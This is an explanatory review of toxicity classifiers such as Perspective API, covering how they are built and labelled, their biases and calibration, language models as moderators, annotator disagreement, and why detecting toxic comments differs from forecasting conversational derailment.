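# Toxicity detection in online discussion, and why it does not forecast derailment

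## Toxicity, incivility and derailment: terms and tasks

Toxicity detection means automatically sorting online comments by whether people would find them rude, disrespectful or likely to drive others away. News sites and forums use it to help their moderators, the staff or volunteers who enforce the rules of a discussion, because there are far more comments than anyone can read. A detector classifies comments already posted. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the newer task of derailment forecasting, in which a program uses a conversation that is still civil to estimate whether one participant will end up attacking another.

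Forecasting derailment might give moderators time to prevent a quarrel instead of only deleting insults after they are posted. Toxicity detectors are already widely used, and they might also work as forecasters if they could pick up faint signs of hostility early. Whether they can depends partly on experimental results and partly on how the terms are defined, and the definitions are less clear-cut than in everyday use.

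### Toxicity, incivility and intolerance

The most influential definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free service that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service also gives separate scores for attributes such as insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks. Google is shutting it down, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day. The definition will remain in use because so many datasets and studies rely on it.

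That definition covers both a comment's manner and its effect on readers, and the effect is less certain. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds, and Twitter data in which toxic conversations grew larger reply trees than others. Some readers leave, while others stay to watch or join in. A comment that makes bystanders leave also need not start a fight, so even a perfect measure of toxicity in Jigsaw's sense would not necessarily measure what happens next in the conversation.

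Hartmann and colleagues explain that toxicity covers rude or unreasonable language generally, whereas hate speech targets people for protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Calling another commenter an idiot is toxic but is not hate speech. People can also express contempt for a group without rude words, and research on incivility helps with such cases.

Scholars of political communication were studying rude comments long before Perspective existed. They use the term incivility, most often to mean bad manners. The University of Utah's *Are You Guilty of Posting Rude Comments to Online News Sites?* (2014) summarises a well-known study by Kevin Coe, Kate Kenski and Stephen Rains, who looked for a needlessly disrespectful tone in more than 6,400 reader comments on the Arizona Daily Star's website. More than one in five comments contained incivility, most often name-calling.

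Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, objected to equating civility with manners, defining politeness as etiquette and civility as respect for the collective traditions of democracy. A driver who cuts someone off, for example, is impolite but does no lasting damage to the common good. Two coders read 268 messages from political newsgroups on Usenet, an early system of internet discussion boards. They marked a message uncivil if its writer threatened democracy, threatened other people's rights or stereotyped someone, and impolite if it contained name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm or the like. They marked 59 messages impolite and 38 uncivil. These were 80 different messages in all, so 17 must have been both. The other 21 uncivil messages, more than half, contained nothing the coders considered impolite.

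Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* makes much the same distinction as Papacharissi, under different names and with far more data. Rossini treats incivility as a matter of tone, so deleting the swear word or insult makes a comment civil without changing its content. Intolerance is a matter of content and covers attacks on people's rights or standing because of who they are, including hate speech. One of Rossini's examples is the claim that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, which can be stated politely. Of 12,330 Brazilian comments on political news, from Facebook and from news sites, 37.8% were uncivil and 7.8% intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant ones were civil. Commenters who gave reasons for an opinion were more likely to be uncivil. The two scholars use "incivility" differently. Papacharissi's incivility is roughly Rossini's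 intolerance, and Rossini's incivility is roughly Papacharissi's impoliteness.

Computer scientists, who build the detectors, have not settled their terms either. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) compares how 23 papers use the terms and finds contradictions. For example, one paper treats toxicity as a kind of offensive speech, while another treats offensive speech as a kind of toxicity. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) says the terms are frequently conflated and gives the example of severe but rational criticism, which may offend people without being toxic.

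*Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025) reports how often uncivil comments were also toxic in 202 toxic threads on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Annotators judged 47% of the 1,025 comments with some uncivil feature to be toxic. The share was 85% for identity attacks and name-calling, but 31% for bitter frustration and 18% for impatience. Because all these comments came from toxic threads, the shares may well be lower elsewhere.

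Incivility is best defined as any breach of the norms of respectful discussion. Toxicity is narrower and describes comments that people judge rude, disrespectful or likely to make others leave the discussion. An impatient reply on GitHub is uncivil, but usually nobody would call it toxic.

### Personal attacks and derailment

Zhang and colleagues define a personal attack as a "rude, insulting, or disrespectful" comment towards another user in the conversation, and they asked their annotators to say who the target was. Swearing about a broken website is therefore not a personal attack, and neither is the remark about welfare and voting, unless somebody directs it at another commenter.

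Derailment is the turn of an initially civil conversation into a personal attack. Zhang and colleagues studied attacks by one of the two people who had opened the conversation, because participants can ignore a passing troll more easily than a collaborator who turns on them. They used Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) enlarged that dataset and added a second from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. Researchers now call the two datasets CGA-Wiki and CGA-CMV, after the title *Conversations Gone Awry*. The event to forecast differs slightly, since CGA-Wiki uses attacks identified by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, while CGA-CMV uses moderators' removal of comments under the forum's rule against being rude or hostile.

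Two conversations in *Conversations Gone Awry* illustrate the problem. Both took place on the Wikipedia talk page for the Dyatlov Pass incident, the unexplained deaths of nine Soviet hikers in 1959, and both concern doubtful sources. In one, an editor asks why the article doesn't mention an altercation with a foreign intelligence group, while conceding that the theory has weak points. Another editor responds by asking whether the proposal is to put a bad source in the article because it exists. In the other, an editor asks whether Wikipedia considers the St. Petersburg Times reliable, notes that the article seems to rely on it heavily, and offers to look for corroboration. A second editor answers that the newspaper is presumably as reliable as any other mainstream news source.

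Nobody in either exchange is abusive. One conversation stayed civil, but the other later broke down, with one editor asking another "What the hell is wrong with you?" Zhang and colleagues imply that the argument over foreign intelligence was the one that derailed. They point to its direct, repeated questioning and to a reply that stonewalls, whereas the editors discussing the newspaper hedge ("it seems", "I would assume") and deal with the question. People can partly predict derailment. On a test set with equal numbers of derailing and civil conversations, they guessed correctly 72% of the time, against 50% for chance.

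### Classifiers and labels

A classifier is a program that assigns an item to a category or scores how well the item fits one. Developers usually build one by collecting comments and giving each a training label, which is the answer the program should produce. They then adjust the program until its outputs come close to those labels. Google's *When computers learn to swear* describes a Perspective score as a measure of how similar a comment is to comments that people had called toxic. A toxicity classifier's outputs therefore reflect what the labelers considered toxic, including their mistakes.

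A post-hoc label is one given after the comment has appeared, but the term is used inconsistently. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil describe CGA-CMV as free of "post-hoc annotation", by which they mean crowdworkers labeling old conversations for research. They do not count a moderator's removal, which also comes after the comment but is done to run the forum rather than to build a dataset. Elsewhere in the same paper, "post-hoc" describes detection itself, as opposed to forecasting. For the question of whether after-the-fact labels can train a program to forecast derailment, both the crowdworker's label and the moderator's removal are post-hoc.

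### The two tasks stated formally

Write a conversation as a sequence of comments u₁, u₂, …, uₙ in order of posting. Detection takes one comment, uₖ, and returns a judgement about that comment:

detection: uₖ → P(uₖ is toxic)

Some detectors also read the earlier comments for context, but the judgement is still about uₖ. Forecasting takes everything up to uₖ and returns a judgement about comments that nobody has written yet:

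forecasting: pₖ = P(attack later | u₁, …, uₖ)

When uₖ₊₁ arrives, the program computes pₖ₊₁, and it does the same for each later comment. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, state the task in essentially this form and add a step that turns probabilities into alerts. Developers choose a threshold T, and the system triggers at the first comment where pₖ is greater than T. From then on, the conversation counts as one forecast to derail. If the system never triggers, the forecast is effectively that the conversation will stay civil.

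The program is not given n. The conversation may stop after the next comment or run on for days, and an attack may come at any point. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil call this the unknown horizon. Earlier researchers avoided this problem in two ways. Some assumed that the time of the event was known in advance, but moderators never know it. Others had the program read a fixed number of comments, often from the start of the conversation, but that window may end before any tension shows or after the attack has happened.

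Detection and forecasting can have opposite correct answers for the same comment. For the last civil comment before an attack, a detector should output "not toxic" and a forecaster should output "this will derail". In CGA-Wiki, annotators checked that the comments before each attack were civil. A flawless detector that gave only yes-or-no verdicts would therefore label all of them "not toxic", as it would the comments in conversations that stay civil, and would never raise an alert in time. Real detectors give graded scores, so comments that fall well short of toxic might still score slightly higher in conversations that are going wrong. How much that difference would help a forecaster is an empirical question.

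Forecasting can also fail for reasons other than a mismatched target. A program trained specifically to forecast usually learns from a single label for the whole conversation, which records how it ended but not which comment raised the risk. Labels for both toxicity and derailment can also be noisy or selective, because annotators disagree and moderators miss things. The remedy depends on the cause, because a better target would do little for a system whose main problem was bad labels.

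### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers score forecasters per conversation. The counts below are rounded from the rates Tran and colleagues report for Gemma 2, an open language model from Google they trained on ChangeMyView conversations. The counts are scaled to 100 conversations that derailed and 100 that did not.

| | Conversation derails | Conversation stays civil |
|---|---|---|
| System triggers | 76 (true positives) | 34 (false positives) |
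| System never triggers | 24 (false negatives) | 66 (true negatives) |

An alert counts as a true positive only if it comes before the attack. Five measures follow from the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all conversations that the system got right: (76 + 66) / 200, or 71%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that were justified: 76 / (76 + 34), or 69%.
- Recall is the share of derailments that the system caught: 76 / (76 + 24), or 76%.
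- The false positive rate is the share of civil conversations that set off an alert: 34 / (34 + 66), or 34%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 72%.

A system that predicted derailment in all 200 conversations would be useless, with a false positive rate of 100%, yet it would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, and hence an F1 of 67%. Gemma 2's F1 of 72% is only five percentage points higher. Precision and F1 also depend on how common derailment is. CGA-Wiki and CGA-CMV pair each derailing conversation with a civil one, whereas the great majority of conversations on a live forum stay civil.

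The same measures apply to detectors, but the unit is a single comment, so a detector's F1 is not comparable to a forecaster's. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Gervais and colleagues (2025) that compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coding of political incivility. No threshold gave an F1 above 0.33. This could mean that Perspective is a bad classifier, or that it is a decent classifier of something other than political incivility.

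## How toxicity classifiers are built and what they measure

What a toxicity score measures depends on which comments the developers collected, what they asked people about them, and how they turned the answers into a number. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) documents these choices for a classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia. Perspective grew out of the same collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, and uses much the same method on a larger scale.

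### Collecting and labeling comments

Wulczyn and colleagues recovered everything added to Wikipedia talk pages by comparing successive versions of each page. A snapshot would have missed many attacks, because editors often delete them soon after they appear. After filtering out bots and standard administrative messages, they had 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015.

Attacks made up only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments, so a program that called every comment harmless would have been right about 99% of the time. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom administrators had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around each block. Attacks made up 16.9% of that group and 11.7% of the combined data, about thirteen times the rate in the random sample. This gave the classifier many more attacks to learn from, but a disproportionate number came from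 blocked users.

Crowdworkers then said whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. They could mark it as attacking the recipient ("you suck"), attacking a third party ("Bob sucks"), quoting somebody else's attack, or attacking in some other way. The team had tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that produced the most agreement on 1,000 trial comments. The classifier did not use the information about targets, so it counts insults to absent third parties as personal attacks, whereas forecasters try to predict attacks on fellow participants.

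At least ten people judged each comment, and each had to pass a ten-question test first. They still disagreed a good deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Similar studies found similar levels of agreement.

Ten answers can be reduced to one label by taking the majority vote or the share of votes for "attack". If seven of the ten are "attack", the first method gives a label of 1 and the second gives 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both, and the choice affects what the classifier's score means.

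### Training the model

The researchers turned each comment into counts, because a classifier needs numbers as input. Their best models counted character n-grams, here runs of up to five characters. These cope well with creative spelling, since "idi0t" still shares the run "idi" with "idiot". But the counts contain almost no information about word order and none about who is speaking to whom.

The simplest model, logistic regression, gives each run of characters a weight, adds up the weighted counts and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

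ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the counts, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, b is a constant and ŷ is the score. Training adjusts the weights to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible over all the labeled comments. For one comment with label y, the loss is

L = −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)

which is smallest when ŷ equals y. If seven annotators in ten saw an attack and the label is 0.7, training pulls the score towards 0.7. If the label is a majority vote, training pulls it towards 1. Wulczyn and colleagues accordingly interpret the score of a model trained on shares as the predicted fraction of annotators who would see an attack. With majority votes, the score is the probability that most annotators would see one.

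Training on shares worked better than training on majority votes, even for predicting the majority's judgment. The best model, a small neural network, reached an AUC of 96.6% with shares and 95.9% with majority votes. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment, so guessing gives 50%.

To test how well a classifier could replace human annotators, the researchers collected twenty crowdworker judgements on each of 8,000 comments. They treated ten of the judgements as the truth and measured how well the classifier and groups of the other annotators predicted it. Groups of three reached an AUC of 95.5% and groups of five reached 97.1%. The classifier reached 97.2%, about the same as a group of five.

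A classifier with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms, because harmless comments on Wikipedia outnumber attacks by about a hundred to one. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425, at which false positives and false negatives are about equal in number. The false positive rate was only 0.34%, but 37% of the comments the classifier flagged were not attacks, and it missed 37% of the real attacks.

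Perspective replaces the character counts with a much larger neural network. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained first on unlabeled text, half from a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages and half from web pages in many languages. The developers blanked out short stretches of this text, and the model learned to fill them in. They then trained it on 38 million records labeled for toxicity, mostly in English, from comments that websites had sent to Perspective for scoring. The model reads raw bytes instead of words from a fixed list, so it handles odd spellings and emoji better.

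Perspective's labels are also proportions. Three to ten raters tag each comment, and the label is the share who called it toxic, according to the website of ModsysML, a software tool, which reproduces parts of Perspective's documentation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude or unreasonable and likely to drive people away, while the raters' instructions accepted either one. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. A long reply that became toxic only in its last paragraph could therefore have scored as harmless.

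### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw intended the score to represent the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. Its documentation, as quoted in a user's question on GitHub, gives the example of "You are an idiot", which might score 0.8 because eight people in ten would perceive it as toxic. That reading is reasonable for a model trained on the share of raters who called each comment toxic, provided the scores are calibrated, meaning that eight raters in ten, on average, call a comment that scores 0.8 toxic.

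Hartmann and colleagues argue that they are not calibrated. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and no real forum looks like that. The difference can be large. Suppose that 0.7 meant exactly a 70% chance of being toxic in the balanced dataset, and that only 1% of the comments on some forum are toxic. If toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same in both places, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a comment with this score on the forum is toxic:

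(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.024

That is a probability of about 2%. Real scores won't match this calculation exactly, but a threshold that works well in one place can easily produce mostly false alarms in another.

The score does not measure severity either. Nearly everyone recognises "You are an idiot" as an insult, so it scores high, although most people would shrug it off. A veiled threat that only half the raters noticed would get a label of 0.5, however much it frightened its target. Perspective has a separate attribute for severe toxicity.

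The raters gave only their opinion of a comment, so their labels contain no information about whether anyone then left the discussion or replied with an insult. The predictive language in Perspective's documentation makes it easier to mistake the score for a forecast. ModsysML's copy describes the scores as predicting the "perceived impact" a comment may have on a conversation, and Jigsaw's definition of toxicity refers to people leaving.

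Users also have to choose a threshold. The documentation suggests 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists studying harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for researchers filtering toxic text out of their data, since low thresholds make bias worse. It advises against fully automated moderation, but The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for news sites' comment software, rejects any comment scoring above 0.8 by default.

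### What classifiers learn besides rudeness

Training rewards a classifier for using anything that distinguishes the toxic comments in its data from the rest, even if it has little to do with toxicity. The best-known example involves identity terms such as "gay". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, tested classifiers of Wikipedia comments on artificial sentences containing these terms. Early models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences like "I am a gay man". Slides from Jigsaw include another example, "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which scored 0.82.

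Abusive commenters mention some groups far more often than other people do, so the names of those groups were overrepresented in the toxic part of the training data, and the models learned to treat the names as a sign of toxicity. This could happen even if the raters made no mistakes. Developers can reduce the problem by adding training examples that correct the imbalance, and Lees and colleagues did something similar for Perspective's 2022 model.

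The problem persists, but its severity varies a lot between systems. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, tested four classifiers on 1,954 recordings in English and Spanish. A simple list of bad words had a high false positive rate, which rose further when a speaker mentioned a social group. Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on data released by Jigsaw, had a low false positive rate, which fell when a speaker mentioned a group. However, its overall performance, measured by F1, was still worse on those recordings.

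Dialect is a harder case because the labels themselves may be wrong. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators' toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets were correlated with features of African American English. Models trained on these datasets reproduced the pattern, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English or by people who identified themselves as African American. The researchers attribute this to annotators' insensitivity to differences in dialect. Selecting a more balanced set of comments or asking more annotators of the same kind would not correct such an error. They proposed prompting annotators to think about a writer's dialect or race before judging a tweet.

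Classifiers also miss implicit hostility. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to understand, and flagged people who were arguing against hate or using slurs for their own group in a friendly way. Perspective also did worse in other languages. It scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10, although it scored the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw knew that classifiers miss subtle hostility, and *Research*, its list of publications and data, includes a study of veiled toxicity and a collection of 44,000 comments labeled for subtler problems such as sarcasm, antagonism and condescension.

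Good results on one dataset also often don't carry over to another. Annotation schemes differ, and every dataset has its own quirks. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reviews research showing that such quirks, combined with weak testing, can inflate reported performance. Perspective often performed poorly outside the kind of data it was built for. Its average accuracy was 58.6% on the test set of *ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset intended to represent the views of different communities. As with the congressional tweets, a different idea of what counts as toxic may partly explain the low accuracy.

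### Language models as moderators

Most of those findings concern classifiers with a single built-in definition of toxicity. A moderator using a general-purpose language model can instead write the rule in ordinary language and submit it with the comment, so changing the rule requires no new training data. Recent tests suggest this works well, at least for posts that people can judge without reading the rest of the discussion.

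The clearest evidence comes from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderators' decisions. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the moderators' own short definitions of rudeness, intolerance and threats, and asked for a yes or no on each post. Four were commercial models, including GPT-5, and three were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The models agreed with the moderators on 84% to 98% of posts. On rudeness, they agreed on 84% to 91%, about as often as the moderators and two of the researchers agreed with one another (83% to 92%). The small models did as well as the commercial ones.

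Chou and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which language models reached an accuracy of only 71% to 73%. Part of the difference probably comes from the data, since the earlier study used comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan labelled by annotators. The new figures also slightly overstate the commercial models' performance, because their providers' safety filters blocked some posts and the researchers counted each blocked post as a "yes".

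False alarms would still be a problem across a whole platform. The language models called 4% to 9% of posts rude even though the moderators and both researchers had agreed that those posts were not. The researchers' sample of 4.3 million text posts included just 26 that moderators had labeled rude. The moderators must have missed many rude posts, but flagging even 4% of the sample would produce more than 170,000 alerts.

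*Optimus* (2025) compares language models with Perspective on conversations with chatbots. Classifiers based on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had an average F1 of 90.3%, against 70% for Perspective and 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged Perspective, because Jigsaw had trained it on forum comments and the researchers used a threshold of 0.5, well below the values that Perspective's documentation recommends.

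Written rules leave room for interpretation, and human moderators often settle doubtful cases by looking at earlier ones. Mazzoni and Failla tested whether past cases also help two automated systems, Jev and Laya, which take instructions in ordinary language and return a choice or a probability instead of free text. For each new post, they retrieved the five most similar past posts, along with the decisions that moderators or annotators had made. With these examples, Jev generally became better at identifying which rule a post had broken and at separating harmful posts from harmless ones. The examples often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at separating the two. Jev's confidence was useful for deciding which cases to send to a human, though it was not consistently calibrated.

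Classifiers have improved since Perspective's early days. Moderators can now adapt one to their own rules in an afternoon, and the best ones agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Hartmann and colleagues object that whoever writes the prompt now decides what counts as toxic, and that people track changes to prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked changes to its model. These studies all tested detection, not forecasting.

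### Judging a comment without its conversation

Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately left the surrounding conversation out of their classifier's input. A classifier that uses only a comment's text is easy to test with invented examples and can be used outside Wikipedia. ModsysML's copy of Perspective's documentation lists context as "coming soon" and says that supplying it would not change the scores.

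Some comments make little sense alone. "Great argument!" looks like praise until one learns that the previous commenter had just called somebody "inherently stupid". Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, used this example and then measured how often context changes people's judgements. They took 250 random comments from Wikipedia talk pages and gave them to two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the title of the discussion and the comment before. Three people in each group judged every comment. The results can be laid out as follows:

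| | Toxic, seen in context | Not toxic, seen in context |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, seen alone | 7 | 4 |
| Not toxic, seen alone | 9 | 230 |

The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%, which Pavlopoulos and colleagues call a small but significant share. It is small mainly because most comments are harmless with or without context. Annotators who saw no context labeled as harmless 9 of the 16 comments that seemed toxic in context.

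Some of these changes must be noise. Each comment had only three judgements, so two groups shown the same thing would also have disagreed sometimes, and the experiment did not measure how often. But the overall shift towards judging comments toxic appeared again in a larger sample, where annotators judged 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context and 1.5% of another 10,000 with it.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues then used the larger sample to test whether context helps classifiers. They trained several kinds of neural network with and without the preceding comment and found no consistent improvement. They also pasted the preceding comment in front of the one that Perspective was scoring. Perspective's AUC rose from 79.3% to 81.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

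This is weak evidence that context is useless. The sample labeled in context contained only 151 toxic comments. With 60% of the data used for training and 20% for testing, each model had about 90 toxic comments to learn from and was tested on about 30. Context changes the label of only some of those, so the models had very few examples of how to use it, and the test was unlikely to detect a modest gain. The researchers blame the scarcity of comments whose label depends on context and ask for larger datasets. They also note that a single preceding comment is a very narrow kind of context, though their annotators had tended to ignore the context altogether when given more of the thread.

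For a later study on Jigsaw's list, researchers released a dataset in which each comment has one label from annotators who saw the previous comment and another from annotators who did not. They then proposed the new task of identifying comments whose perceived toxicity depends on context. If only a few comments need their context, a program that could find them would let moderators read the context only for those comments.

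Text also lacks tone of voice, and Bell and colleagues measured its effect. They trained two classifiers on both speech and text, but gave only one of them the audio during testing. That classifier raised fewer false alarms when speakers mentioned a social group than the one working from transcripts. Correcting the transcripts by hand barely changed the number of these false alarms, which suggests that the useful information was in the voice. However, the classifier with audio also had the lowest F1 of the four they tested.

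Written comments have no tone of voice, so a classifier needs other clues to what the writer means. Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to consider who is speaking, who the target is and what came before. This would help tell a slur from a friendly use of the same word, but it would also mean holding more personal data about the people involved, including the targets of abuse. It is still unclear from recent tests of language models how much context would help. Chou and colleagues excluded all replies from their Bluesky sample, and suggest that future studies include the whole thread.

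### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective in February 2026. The reasons given in Perspective API's closing notice are that AI has advanced and that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service.

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and researchers came to depend on it as heavily as publishers did. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 evaluated Perspective itself, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter their training text. The remaining 18 were critiques. Researchers kept using Perspective after its closure was announced. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on its scores, partly because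 of the service's standing in academic research.

Using one tool for so many purposes made evaluation circular. Researchers labeled data with Perspective, trained models on the labels, and then used Perspective again to grade the models. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would be graded as correct when it repeated them.

The measurements were not stable either, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text used to test language models, about 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 changed in the opposite direction. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a toxicity ranking. A researcher comparing Perspective scores from two different years could mistake an update for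 a change in people's behavior.

After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check such results by running Perspective again. Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which researchers must get from the original datasets, and some of those may have since lost comments.

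Perspective has no straightforward replacement. Detoxify is open, but it was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free but could change without notice, as Perspective did. Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier with both proper version records and documentation of what it measures and where that measure stops applying. For new studies, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open models alongside them. They recommend using the archived scores only for comparison with older work. Derailment researchers who want Perspective's scores for conversations outside the archive have until 31 December to collect them.

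## Annotator disagreement and how labels are combined

Developers usually ask several people whether each comment is toxic, and those people often disagree. A classifier normally learns from one label per comment, so the developers have to combine the conflicting answers. Different methods of combining them can produce different labels from the same votes.

### How much annotators disagree

Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

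α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is how often two people who judged the same comment gave different answers. Dₑ, the expected disagreement, is how often two answers picked at random from the whole dataset would differ. If 10% of all answers are "toxic", two random answers differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If two people judging the same comment differ 9% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Alpha is only 0.5 despite 91% agreement because random answers would agree 82% of the time.

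Under a common rule of thumb, an alpha of up to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair and 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate. Wulczyn and colleagues' alpha of 0.45 for personal attacks on Wikipedia was therefore moderate, and many toxicity datasets have lower alphas. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) calculates alpha for comments from Civil Comments, a defunct commenting platform for news sites. Alpha was 0.14 for the original 2017 ratings, and between 0.20 and 0.27 for three groups of people who rated a sample of the comments in 2022.

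Even annotators with experience of subjective labeling often disagree about toxicity. Dutta and colleagues gave 50 of these comments to two small groups of such annotators. Agreement on toxicity was 0.27 among six people with at least five years' experience and 0.40 among four people with one year's experience. The researchers had chosen comments from across the range of earlier disagreement, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. The less experienced group agreed very well about profanity (0.81) but hardly at all about whether a comment would make them leave the discussion (0.20). The low agreement about leaving is a difficulty for Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which refers to people leaving.

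The largest survey is *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). In it, 17,280 Americans rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each comment, and all five gave the same rating only 15% of the time. This figure overstates how much people disagree, because the researchers deliberately included many comments likely to divide people and counted "not at all" against "slightly" toxic as a disagreement.

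*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reduced the same ratings to yes or no, counting "moderately toxic" and above as toxic. The five raters still split three to two on 30% of comments.

The number of annotators also matters when comparing such figures. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), Arhin, Baldini and colleagues relabeled 100 posts from HateXplain, a dataset of hateful, offensive and ordinary posts. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the posts, but all five agreed on only 56%.

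### Error, ambiguity and different thresholds

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reducible disagreements, which would disappear if annotators had more time or could see the missing context, from irreducible ones, which would remain because people hold different opinions. Voting is a sensible way to correct careless mistakes, since most annotators will probably have read the comment properly. When opinions differ, a vote only shows which opinion was more common among the people asked.

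Some of the disagreement comes from individual annotators being inconsistent. In a small test by Arhin and colleagues, two of the researchers labeled the same 100 posts twice, at least a week apart. On average, their second label matched their own first label for 91% of the posts.

Other comments are ambiguous. HateXplain includes the fragment "why Arabs lose wars", which could be bigotry or the title of an essay on military history. Dutta and colleagues give a subtler example, a reply that begins "Another great 'zinger'. You're an amusing fellow." One annotator might read it as harassment and another as just a sardonic joke.

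Annotators may also understand a comment but set different thresholds for labeling it. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for evidence of this in HateXplain, where three crowdworkers had labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on almost half of the training posts. In the test set, 43% of the disagreements were only over whether a post was hate speech or offensive.

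HateXplain's annotators had also highlighted the words that led them to their answer. For posts disputed between "hateful" and "offensive", Muhumuza and colleagues calculated each pair of annotators' overlap by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. Among pairs who had chosen different labels, the overlap was at least 0.3 in 73% of cases and above 0.5 in 58%. Some of these pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Their average overlap was no lower than that of pairs who had chosen the same label.

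This counts against misreading as the main cause. If one annotator had skimmed or misunderstood the post, the two would probably have picked out different words. However, the evidence covers only posts that all three annotators considered at least offensive, so little can be inferred from it about disputes over whether a comment is offensive at all, which are more likely to involve mild hostility. With only three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers also couldn't tell cultural differences from personal ones.

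In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) examined individual disagreements by hand. They built a dataset of Reddit threads in six languages, and three people labeled each comment in context. Agreement on whether a comment might be toxic averaged 0.42 on Fleiss's kappa, a statistic similar to alpha. Annotators who saw a toxic implication also answered detailed questions about it, such as whom it concerned and whether it was about that person's behavior or character.

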